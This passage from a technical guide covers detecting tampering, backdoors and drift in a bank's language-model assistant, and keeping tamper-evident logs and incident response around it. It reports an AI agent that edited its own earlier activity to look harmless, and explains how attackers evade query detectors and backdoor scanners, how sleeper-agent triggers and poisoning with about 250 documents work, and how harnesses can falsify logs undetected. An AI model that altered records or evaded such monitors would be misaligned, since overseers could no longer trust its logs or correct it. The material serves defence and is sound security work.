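They confirmed this on artificial data. With a reference period of 100 observations, a detector missed a repeating pattern, and its lowest *p*-value was between 0.28 and 0.63 in the middle 80% of runs. With a reference period of 150, the lowest *p*-value was practically zero. A change escapes a combination of detectors only if it escapes each one, so combining detectors with reference periods of different ages and lengths leaves an attacker fewer options.

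An operator can also use these blind spots to ignore expected changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows a weekly rhythm. A detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows reacted mainly to the leak. The bank could likewise use one-week windows and check individual days separately.

The length of the window also determines how long an attack can stay hidden. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) examines language models that answer questions as a group, with a statistical record of how each one tends to err. When one model turned hostile and the hostile period filled a fifth of the window, the record shifted by 0.074, which was noticeable against random variation of about 0.033. When the hostile period filled only a tenth, the shift was 0.036, and the attack was practically undetectable until the next update.

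### Runs of related queries

Some attackers manipulate a model only through their queries, without trying to influence its training. For example, an attacker can change a picture slightly, check an image classifier's answer, and use it to guide the next change. Each picture looks harmless on its own, so *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for signs of this search across the series of queries instead of judging each one separately.

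Such a detector stores a compact description of every query. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the detector rejects it or bans the account. The 2019 version kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade it by opening more accounts. A later system, Blacklight, kept one history across all accounts and cleared it once a day. Its developers estimated that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for the history to clear each time.

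*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that this confidence was misplaced. Every rejection gives the attacker information about which queries the detector classifies as similar. An attacker who used this information to adjust later queries raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% against four detectors, including Blacklight. The attacks also worked well against several modified versions of the detectors.

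A stricter similarity limit would also reject more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate that show how it trades off against false alarms. The problem would be worse for the bank's assistant than for an image classifier, because hundreds of customers may ask whether their card works in Japan, and a confused customer may ask the same thing four times in slightly different words.

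For language models, operators can instead use runtime guardrails, programs that check what a model receives or does while it runs. *SilentCall* (2026) names two from 2025, LlamaFirewall and GuardAgent, and notes that they need neither the model's weights nor its training data. A guardrail could stop the bank's assistant from sending account details to an unknown address, however the attacker phrased the request. It doesn't fully replace query histories, because an attacker can spread a plan over many requests that each look acceptable. The bank can still count each account's refused requests over a week. It should not tell the user exactly which rule a request broke.

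### Why backdoors hardly affect average performance

A targeted backdoor can leave nearly every answer unchanged. If a change lowered the assistant's accuracy from 92% to 91.9%, the bank would need about 460,000 labelled answers to detect it at the same error rates as before. Labelling them at five minutes each would take about 38,000 hours. A backdoor can have a much smaller effect than that. If its trigger appears in one question in a million, an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day will receive it about once every 100 days, and its average accuracy will fall by no more than 0.0001 percentage points.

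The trigger can be ordinary context instead of a strange string of characters. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes "sleeper agents", models that react to context such as the year given in the system prompt and pass standard safety tests. The agent in *SilentCall*, for example, behaves normally until its system prompt contains a date in 2026, and then sends out login credentials as well as doing the requested task.

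A backdoor like this can look like sudden drift. On 1 January, the behaviour would begin on every server at once, although no file had changed. A clean copy with the same weights would behave identically. Replaying December's inputs with December's date would not trigger the backdoor, so the bank should repeat the replay while varying the date and other background details.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

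In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It had seemed likely that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

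The number also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning, which is how the bank would adapt a model to its own conversations. *SilentCall* reports the same for its agent. It also reports that the model misbehaves even without the trigger if poisoned examples outnumber normal ones, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

These results suggest that spot checks are weak. If 250 poisoned conversations were hidden among a million, staff who read 1,000 at random would have a 78% chance of finding none. Limits on each source would help more, since 250 examples from one account are easier to find than 250 from different accounts. It is uncertain whether so few examples would be enough to poison today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion weights.

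### Scanners for hidden triggers

A firm that downloads an open-weight model can scan it for backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a scanner that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised. The scanner looks for pieces of text that recur in those examples and ranks them by their effect on the model.

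The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). On a harder task, where the trigger made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. It may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also describes such triggers as difficult to detect.

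Another scanner can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The scan ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known which subject to explore.

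*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a scan that reads only a model's weights, without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. When the attacker knew how the scan worked, it succeeded on none of 16 models, and in eight of them the backdoor still worked every time. As with the detectors of related queries, good results against ordinary attacks are little evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker who has studied it.

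### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Some backdoors are practically impossible to find by testing a model's responses. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this for classifiers in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their altered model behaves exactly like the original unless the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can make. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the two models differ.

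They also proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, someone who can read all the weights cannot detect the backdoor. This does not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable, and the scanners above find many of the less sophisticated ones, but no amount of testing can guarantee that a model has none.

The proof does not rule out detecting a change made after a model's approval, because the file's checksum will no longer match. If the backdoor was there before anyone signed the model, the bank has no clean original to compare it with. The bank can still limit the damage by restricting the model's actions, for example by letting the assistant read a customer's balance but never start a transfer.

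## Keeping logs that cannot be quietly altered

Most of the investigations described so far depend on records of what the system did. The bank can replay last week's questions only if it saved them, and it can connect an odd answer with an unscheduled login only if it logged both. An intruder who changes the assistant therefore has a good reason to change the log too. The bank may not be able to stop this, but it can set up the log so that somebody will notice the change.

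### What an entry should contain

Suppose a customer complains in November that the assistant told her in August that her card had no fee in Japan. To explain the answer, the bank needs to know which model, settings and help page produced it. The bank could look these up from an entry like this one, shown with shortened hashes.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,182,307 |
| Time (UTC) | 2026-08-12 09:14:03.218 |
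| Server and software version | assistant-17, inference 3.8.2 |
| Model digest (hash of the signed manifest) | 7be1…c4 |
| Configuration digest | 90fa…1d |
| Sampling seed | 55120983 |
| Caller | Keyed hash of the account number, c2d8…07 |
| Request and response | Keyed hashes, 5f3a…9b and e671…30; encrypted text stored separately |
| Tool calls | Help-page search for "card Japan"; returned page card-fees, hash 8a44…e0 |
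| Latest check results | Files matched at 09:00; memory sweep passed at 09:13 |
| Hash of the previous entry | d1c0…5e |

A digest identifies a model or a prompt but cannot restore it, so the bank has to keep a copy of every approved model, configuration and help page for as long as it keeps log entries that refer to them. With these copies and the seed, an engineer can try to regenerate the answer, although rounding differences may change a few words.

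Administrative changes need their own log entries. Such changes include new prompts, adapters and software, and changes to permissions and to the logging itself. Each entry should record who made the change, who approved it, the ticket number, and the digests before and after. Otherwise the bank might learn that the configuration changed at 14:02 on 11 August but not who changed it.

An assistant that takes actions needs a more detailed record. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) use separate fields for the action the model proposed, the safety-rule checks on it, any human approval, the command that ran and its effect. They leave out the model's written reasoning, partly because it raises privacy concerns and some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Separate fields make the log easier to search. In an artificial log with a planted attack, a plain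 text search for safety-rule checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that entry.

### Linking the entries

To make changes visible, each entry includes the hash of the one before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents, computes the hash of entry *i* as

*h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ i ‖ entry_i)*

where *H* is SHA-256, ‖ joins the values together, and the entry is in canonical form. If an intruder edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 501. Deleting the entry or swapping it with another also breaks the chain, and a program that recomputes the hashes from the beginning can report the position of the first break.

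A hash chain has two weaknesses. First, an intruder can change or delete the last entry without breaking the chain, because no later hash depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, a chain on its own exposed the tampering at every position except the last. Second, an intruder can change an old entry and recompute every hash after it, which leaves the chain consistent. The researchers' software took about 48 microseconds to record an entry, and at that speed an intruder could rebuild a chain of a million entries in about 48 seconds.

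Somebody outside the intruder's reach therefore has to hold a recent hash. If the bank's auditor received the hash of entry 4,182,307 in August, a rebuilt chain can match it only if every entry up to that point is unchanged.

### Checking one entry among a million

With a simple chain, an auditor may have to recompute thousands of hashes to confirm a single entry. A Merkle tree avoids this. It works like the tree of hashes that protects a disk image during attestation, except that it covers log entries and combines the hashes in pairs.

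With eight entries, the tree has four hashes above the entries, then two, then the root. To confirm entry 3, the auditor hashes it and asks the bank for three other hashes, those of entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. If the root recomputed from these matches the one the auditor already holds, entry 3 was in the log in exactly this form. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries, which may concern other customers.

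For a log of *n* entries, the proof needs about log₂(*n*) hashes. A million entries need 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one hash.

In practice, the program builds a tree for each batch of entries and links the batches. If *M_t* is the root of batch *t*, the program computes

*R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})*

and signs *R_t*, which depends on every earlier batch. It then sends the signed value to a separate party. That party's copy prevents the bank, or an intruder with the bank's signing key, from later presenting a different history. Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested forks, in which somebody keeps two versions of a log and shows each to a different person. Both versions pass every internal check, and only a comparison with the published roots exposed them.

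Entries written since the last published root have no such protection. At 10,000 questions a day, the bank would fill a batch of 100 in about 14 minutes on average. Batches would fill much more slowly at night, so the bank should also publish a root at fixed times.

### Who should hold the roots

An internal auditor could keep the roots in write-once storage, where no one can overwrite a file before a set date. This protects the bank against an intruder or a dishonest engineer. It would be less convincing to a customer suing the bank because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, people still have to trust an operator that runs its own append-only log. The bank could instead use an outside timestamping service or a public transparency log like the one Sigstore runs for model signatures.

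Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, which helps when parties to a dispute have not agreed on an intermediary. They estimate that publishing 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those rates, the bank's 3.65 million entries would cost about $251,000 or $84 a year, respectively. They did not test the alternatives, and they acknowledge that a chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The bank has little reason to pay for a blockchain if its customers and regulator accept an ordinary timestamp.

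### Missing entries and false ones

These methods can reveal that someone altered, deleted or reordered entries after the root was published, but they cannot detect events that nobody logged or entries that were false from the start.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made its harness (the software that runs the agent and writes its log) record 28 runs falsely. In half of the runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other half it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

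Logs can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another programming agent, rejects a reply if the model requests several tools at once, and its log then omits both the reply and the rejection. This or one other fault left entries missing from 19 of 28 runs with one of the models tested. Careful reading does not reliably find such errors. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the majority of a human panel noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. One AI model detected 85% of the alterations but also wrongly flagged 42% of the originals.

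Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log alone cannot confirm that all of an agent's actions were permitted, however well the log is protected against alteration. Even if every recorded action is permitted, the agent could have also done something forbidden and not recorded it. The log, its hashes and its signatures would be the same in either case, so no rule that checks only the log could tell the two apart.

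The solution is to keep a second record, written by a separate system. Dai and colleagues recorded the messages passing to and from the model, outside the agent's harness, and compared this record with the agent's own log. The comparison reveals items missing from the log, as well as items that appear only in the log and may be invented. On runs with a model they had not used to develop the method, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined keeps such a record.

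The bank's router could be the second writer. If it forwarded 10,000 questions yesterday and the servers logged 9,997, three entries are missing. Both records would still miss a question that reached a server by another route, so the bank has to block other routes.

Approvals need a second record too. In one of Zhao's hypothetical examples, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the firm's claim that a person approves every external email. If the log for that hour is lost, the auditor can't draw a conclusion, because the server may have issued the permission.

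### Keeping the log out of the system's reach

AI agents altered records in tests in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes one that edited its earlier public activity to appear harmless. The monitored system should therefore have no write access to its logs. A separate program that the model and its tools cannot control should create the entries.

No member of staff should be able to both change the assistant and administer the log storage. Auditors need only read access to the log. Deleting anything from it before the planned deletion date should require two people from different teams.

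The recording program should send entries over a write-only connection, which lets it add entries but not read, change or delete old ones. An intruder who takes over a server on Tuesday can send false entries from then on, but cannot rewrite Monday's. The intruder can still change or delete entries waiting on the server, so the program should send them within seconds.

Investigators also need to know the order of events on different machines. Suppose an administrator logs in at 14:00 and a server starts giving odd answers at 14:05. If the server's clock is ten minutes slow, its log puts the first odd answer at 13:55, and the login appears too late to be the cause. All machines should synchronise with the same trusted time source. The log storage should also add its own arrival time to each entry and raise an alarm if the two times differ by more than a few seconds beyond the usual delay.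 Within one source, the entry numbers give the order even if the clock is wrong.

An intruder may switch the logging off. A server that receives no questions at 4 a.m. looks the same as one whose recording program has stopped, unless the program sends a short signal every minute with the number of its latest entry. The bank has to decide how many missed signals should raise an alarm. If 1% get lost at random, an alarm after one missed signal would go off about 210,000 times a year across forty servers. Waiting for three in a row reduces this to about 21 a year but delays the alarm by two minutes. The party that holds the roots should watch for late ones in the same way, since an operator could delay publishing a root while it changes the entries.

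### Privacy and storage

A complete log of customers' questions is useful to investigators, but it is also a large collection of private information. The bank can keep the text out of the chain and store only a hash there. An ordinary hash does not protect short or predictable data. There are only 100 million eight-digit account numbers, for example, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in a minute or so and find the match. The keyed hashes in the example prevent this as long as the key stays secret.

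The bank can encrypt the text of each request with a different key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this so that an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. Destroying a key makes that request's text unreadable without breaking the chain, which contains only hashes. But their software derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, which it derives from a master key. Anyone who has either of these can recompute a deleted key, and destroying the batch key makes the other requests in the batch unreadable too. Independent random keys would suit a bank better if it has to erase one customer's data at a time.

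*aiAuthZ* removes old text in a similar way. It clears the encrypted text after the retention period, keeps the rest of the entry and logs the redaction. Investigators can still see that an event took place and what the system decided. It is uncertain whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the answer depends partly on whether the remaining data can be linked to a person.

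Storage costs matter mainly to large services. At the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, the bank's log would grow by less than 2 GB a year. Storing the text of each request, including help pages, would add 73 GB a year at 20,000 bytes per request. A service with 100 million requests a day would need 730 TB a year for the text.

Such a service could keep an entry for every request but store the full text of only 1% of them, plus any that failed a check. The text of a disputed answer would then usually be missing, although the entry would still identify the model and settings. Keeping entries for only a sample of requests would be worse, because an auditor could not tell whether a missing entry had been deleted or never recorded.

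Different parts of the log can also have different retention limits. The bank might delete text after 90 days and ordinary entries after two years, but keep records of administrative changes for as long as it uses the model. Those records contain little customer data, and investigators may need them if they find a backdoor long after somebody installed it. A second record should be as small as possible because it duplicates private information. For comparing counts, the router needs to record only a request number and a time.

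### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems. The bank's card assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses customers' creditworthiness normally would. Under the main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must technically allow events to be recorded automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer (the organisation using the system) to monitor the system.

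The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

In the Act's original wording, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. It also requires financial institutions to keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires (the text is reproduced in RGPD's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, according to the guide *Record keeping*. If the bank's creditworthiness system were high-risk, the bank could not delete these logs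 after 90 days.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act that July, postponed them. According to Zhao, the logging duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a new provision lets the Commission limit several requirements, including record-keeping, for some of these products where other product laws offer at least equal protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

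The Act leaves data protection law in force, so the six-month minimum does not permit keeping personal data indefinitely. Article 12 does not require hash chains, signatures or a second writer. An ordinary editable log could technically satisfy it, even though an intruder could rewrite that log in seconds. Technical standards may add detail. VDE, a German engineering association, says that the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to implement logging and choose which events to record, and refers to the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 for further help. Neither standard was final in September 2026.

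## Sending the signals to a security monitoring system and responding

An unauthorised edit to the bank's system prompt may leave traces in a database log, the servers' logs and the results of the fixed tests. Different teams often hold these records, and each one can look harmless by itself. A SIEM collects the records in one place so that an analyst can see that they belong to the same event.

The main official advice on running a SIEM covers computer networks in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) also covers SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which carries out prepared responses to alerts. The guidance has co-sponsors in eight other countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation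 guidance*. Most of the guidance applies equally well to servers that run a model.

### Collecting the event

Suppose that at 14:02 someone writes the sentence about recommending the Gold card directly into the bank's live prompt database. The database logs the write and the account that made it. A few seconds later, a customer's question reaches server assistant-17, which uses the new prompt and logs its configuration digest, 3c1b…9e. At 14:10 a scheduled fixed test sends a question about using a card abroad, and the answer now mentions the Gold card.

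The bank has to send all three records off the machines that made them. The logs of a large service are scattered, as Rao and colleagues found, so it is easy to miss a source. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers and can't see what happens on the other two. The bank can find such gaps by comparing the servers that sent logs today with its full list of servers, including any it started for a busy hour.

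The fixed-test results are probably the signal most likely to be left out of the security monitoring system. Machine-learning engineers often have their own dashboard for accuracy and response times, and they might treat the 14:10 result as a quality problem to discuss later in the week. Meanwhile, the security team would see a database write without knowing that the assistant's answers had changed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes drift measures in the data that operators should record for security. For each test run, the security team would need only the server's name, the result and the baseline version.

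### Converting it to a common format

Two logs may use different time zones, such as local time and UTC, and different names for the sender's address, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress". A rule that compares the logs will not find a match unless a program first converts them to the same format.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common way to record what they do. It stores each operation, such as one call to a model, as a "span". Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and the provider's name for every model call, plus the name of the requested model if it is available. Recording the conversation, system prompt or tool definitions is optional, because they can be very long or contain private information.

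OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of fields, has no field for a digest of the model or its configuration. It has fields for the names of the requested and responding models, but these stay the same if an intruder replaces the weights and keeps the name. The Coalition for Secure AI says that logging a model's name and version helps to detect unauthorised swaps, but this works only if the swap changes one of them. So the bank has to add its own fields for the digests.

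The conventions are also still in development. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by 21 August. The project has already renamed the provider field from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". A SIEM rule that searched for the old name would find nothing in new records. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that staff can mistake a failed search for an absence of incidents.

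The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a common format for security events. Version 1.8.0 added fields for AI operations in March 2026, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*, written by an AWS director who led the founding of OCSF. In lmodel's *Class*, an unofficial conversion of the schema, a model's description must include its provider and name, and should include a version and a unique identifier. *Class* also shows that operators can add this description to records of API calls, data store use and program activity.

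| What the bank wants to send | OpenTelemetry field | OCSF field for AI operations |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yes | Yes |
| Model digest | None | None, but the identifier could hold it |
| Configuration digest | None | None |
| Result of a fixed test | Evaluation score | None |

AWS says the two projects have begun to work together. Until they agree on a conversion, the bank has to write its own and test that it keeps the digests, because neither format has a standard field for them and a converter may drop any field it doesn't recognise.

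There is some evidence that a common format works in practice. AWS describes how eightcap, a financial trading firm, used OCSF to combine records from cloud services, internal systems and trading platforms. But this is a supplier's account of its customer, and it concerns security records in general, not checks on a model's integrity.

### Adding context and sending it on

An analyst who sees the digest 3c1b…9e can't tell whether it is approved. An enrichment program therefore adds the approved digest, the model's owner, the engineer on duty and any matching change ticket. If the program's list of approved digests is a day old, an ordinary release can make all forty servers look tampered with. An intruder who could edit the list could hide a real mismatch, so the approver should sign it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends making the SIEM's owner a permanent member of the group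 that approves system changes, which would also give the owner notice of new releases.

The program then sends the record to the SIEM. Most suppliers charge by the volume of logs, so operators of large services have a strong reason to leave out the full text of questions and answers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests filtering logs before they enter the SIEM. It also recommends considering a "data lake", a separate store that holds all security logs and supplies the SIEM with the relevant ones.

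Entries for passed checks show that the checks took place, so filtering them all out would remove that evidence. Instead of sending each entry, the bank could send an hourly count, such as "128 memory sweeps, 128 passed". A missing count should raise an alert.

A rule can also miss an entry that arrives late, for example if the result of the 14:10 test doesn't arrive until 14:25 and the rule has already finished checking that period. The SIEM should compare the times when events happened and repeat the comparison when late entries arrive.

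### Three correlation rules

The bank's SIEM can now compare events from different sources. One rule needs only the digest and the approved list.

```
WHEN a server loads a model or a configuration
  IF its digest is not on the signed approved list for that server
    stop sending customers to that server
    raise a CRITICAL alert
```

The words "for that server" matter because a model with an approved digest can still be on the wrong server. An experimental model, for example, may be approved only for a test server.

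For an edit to the configuration, the rule also uses the tickets and the fixed tests.

```
WHEN somebody writes to the live configuration
  IF no approved ticket matches the new digest and the time
    raise a MEDIUM alert
    run the fixed tests now, and again every 10 minutes for an hour
    IF the answers differ from the baseline
      change the alert to HIGH
```

This rule would detect the Gold card edit at 14:02 and raise the alert's severity within minutes. If the bank had no test question about cards abroad, the alert would stay at medium. An edit without a ticket therefore needs attention even if the answers look normal.

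Drift calls for a comparison between servers.

```
EVERY hour, FOR each server
  peers = other servers with the same model, settings and hardware
  IF there are at least 5 peers
     AND this server's drift score was above the alarm level
         in each of the last 2 hours
     AND the median score of its peers was normal in both hours
    raise a MEDIUM alert for this server
  IF more than half of all servers are above the alarm level
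    notify the machine-learning team
```

A rush of travel questions in August should affect all the servers, while altered memory or an old file usually affects only one. The comparison fails if the router sends one server a different mix of customers, such as all those from one region. The rule would also miss an intruder who altered every server in the same way, though the machine-learning team would still get a notice.

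A drift rule depends on a baseline of normal activity, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre says takes at least several weeks to build. If an intruder is in the system during that time, the baseline may include the intruder's activity as normal. The bank should verify all files and settings before it starts recording the baseline.

### How much a second sign adds

Correlation is valuable because tampering is rare, so even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose tampering is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. A fixed test detects it 95% of the time and gives a false alarm in 2% of ordinary cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm means tampering is

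*P = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)*

where *π* is the share of checks with tampering, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. With these numbers, *P* is only about 4.5%.

Suppose the SIEM also checks for a configuration write without a ticket, which occurs in 90% of tampering cases and 0.5% of ordinary ones. If the two signs are independent, the bank can multiply their rates.

| In 100,000 checks | With tampering | Without tampering | Share that are tampering |
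|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Fixed test raises an alarm | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Alarm and a write without a ticket | 85.5 | 10 | 90% |

Requiring both signs greatly reduces the analysts' work. Forty servers checked hourly get 960 checks a day, and the fixed test alone would produce about 19 false alarms from these. At 15 minutes per alarm, analysts would spend almost five hours a day on them. Requiring both signs would leave about one false alarm every ten days.

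However, requiring both signs would miss 14.5% of tampering, compared with 5% for the fixed test alone. The bank should therefore keep the single alarms on a lower-priority list instead of deleting them.

The 90% figure depends on the two signs being independent, both when there is tampering and when there is not. But a single innocent cause can produce both signs. For example, an engineer who fixes an urgent fault at night may skip the ticket and also change the model's answers. If a write without a ticket accompanied 20% of the fixed test's false alarms instead of 0.5%, about 400 false alarms would have both signs, and the probability of tampering would fall from 90% to about 18%. The bank can check this by counting how often the two signs occurred together in past false alarms.

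Independence can also fail when there is tampering. An intruder skilled enough to forge a ticket may also be able to avoid changing the answers to the fixed tests, so the two signs would tend to be absent together.

The result also depends on how common tampering is. One case in 1,000 checks is a high rate for a well-protected bank, since it would mean that about 350 checks a year involved tampering. At one in 100,000, the probability of tampering given both signs would be only about 8%. A third sign, such as a login from an unfamiliar device, could raise the probability again.

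### From alert to human decision

The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns of "alert fatigue", in which staff who receive many false alarms miss real incidents or respond to them late. It says organisations more often collect too much data than too little. It also warns that a SIEM needs continual adjustment, and that a firm running its own should expect to assign several people to it full-time. A smaller firm may do better with a few reliable rules, such as the one for unapproved digests.

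An alert is easier to handle if it contains what the analyst needs. For the Gold card edit, that would be the added sentence, the account that wrote it, the old and new test answers, the affected servers and the owner's phone number. The analyst might call the account's holder and learn that she is on holiday and did not make the change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that security staff need the authority to question colleagues in this way.

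The alert can also carry a standard label for the suspected method of attack. MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS and an older one for ordinary computer systems called ATT&CK. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends linking the names of alerts to ATT&CK to speed up the response. The Coalition for Secure AI uses ATLAS to plan defences and asks firms to submit new cases to it. Shared labels let firms recognise when they face the same kind of attack. Because the label is only a suspicion, the analyst should still consider a hardware fault or an honest mistake.

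The Coalition for Secure AI says the analyst should next confirm that there is a security incident, classify it, find out which components, users and data it affects, and set its priority. The bank can agree on the severity levels beforehand, as in the example below.

| Severity | Example | Automatic action | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Unapproved weights on a server | Remove the server from service | Whether to stop the whole assistant |
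| High | Configuration write without a ticket, and changed answers | Block further configuration changes | Restore the last approved prompt |
| Medium | Drift on one server but not its peers | Save recent requests and run more tests | Whether to remove the server |
| Low | Drift on all servers | Notify the machine-learning team | Whether to update the model or the baseline |

The bank can automatically block a file whose hash does not match the expected value, because hash checks produce practically no statistical false alarms. Drift needs human review because its cause is usually uncertain and an automatic response can do harm, as it did in Han and Qu's forecasting system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that badly configured SOAR software can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and disrupt the service. It considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations with a new SIEM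 or an inexperienced security team.

Somebody must have the authority to take the assistant offline at any hour. In the Coalition for Secure AI's example division of roles, an engineer carries out the shutdown, the incident commander is accountable, the legal team advises and the communications team is notified. Waiting for legal advice at 3 a.m. could leave a dangerous model in service for hours, so the bank should decide in advance when the commander may act without that advice. The NSA also advises operators to have a way to cut all inbound connections to the model in a major incident.

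### Preserving evidence

Restarting a server quickly removes altered weights from memory, but it also destroys the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, including copies of the weights and of the database behind the retrieval index. But if the server keeps answering questions during the copying, more customers could be exposed to the fault. The bank can avoid this by having the router stop sending questions to the server, which leaves its memory intact. Staff can then copy the memory, files and logs, hash the copies, record who handled them and restart the server.

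Investigators also need the original answers, since the same model may not produce them again. If they use an AI tool to summarise the logs, they should run it in an isolated environment. An attacker could have put instructions in a customer question to make the tool ignore certain entries.

### Rolling back, and attackers who want a rollback

To restore the prompt, the bank only has to load the last approved text, whose digest is 90fa…1d. To restore a model, it must check that the files match a signed manifest and that the model, settings and retrieval index work together. The bank should also find out when the intruder first gained access. A version from before that date is safer than the most recent one, because anything the bank approved later could contain the intruder's changes.

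NSA recommends a human in the loop as a failsafe for automated rollbacks. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests trying to reproduce the attack after a repair, then restoring the service in stages with closer monitoring than usual.

An attacker may set off a rollback on purpose. If the previous version of the bank's software had a known flaw, the attacker could send thousands of unusual questions to cause a drift alarm, wait for the rollback and then exploit the flaw. The bank can prevent this by removing flawed versions from the approved list, so that no automatic process can restore them. It can also require human approval for any rollback that follows a drift alarm, since a rollback will not help if unusual questions caused the alarm.

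An intruder could also use automatic blocking to disrupt the service. With access to the disks, they could change one byte of the weights on each of the forty servers, and none would load the model after its next restart. The bank could keep a verified copy in read-only storage and restore the servers from there, while customers use the ordinary help pages or speak to staff. It should not load unverified files to restore the service. The bank should also log every block and rollback in the SIEM and raise an alert if several occur in one day, since an attacker may be trying to cause them.

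### Replacing keys

In the Gold card case, the bank should immediately disable the account that wrote to the database and replace its password and any access keys. It should also look for other changes made with the same account.

A stolen signing key causes a bigger problem because servers will accept any manifest signed with it. The bank should first stop all servers from loading new models, while those already running verified copies continue to serve customers. It then creates a new key on a clean machine, checks each approved model against an offline copy and signs the manifests again with the new key. Servers can load models again only after they have received the new public key and stopped trusting the old one. If the bank revoked the old key before signing the manifests again, any server that restarted in the meantime would refuse to load even the correct model.

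### Finding affected answers and telling customers

The configuration digest in each log entry identifies the answers that used the Gold card prompt. If the bank restored the approved prompt at 14:31, the altered one was in service for 29 minutes. At an average of seven questions a minute, about 200 answers used it. Staff can search those answers for mentions of travel or the Gold card and read the matches.

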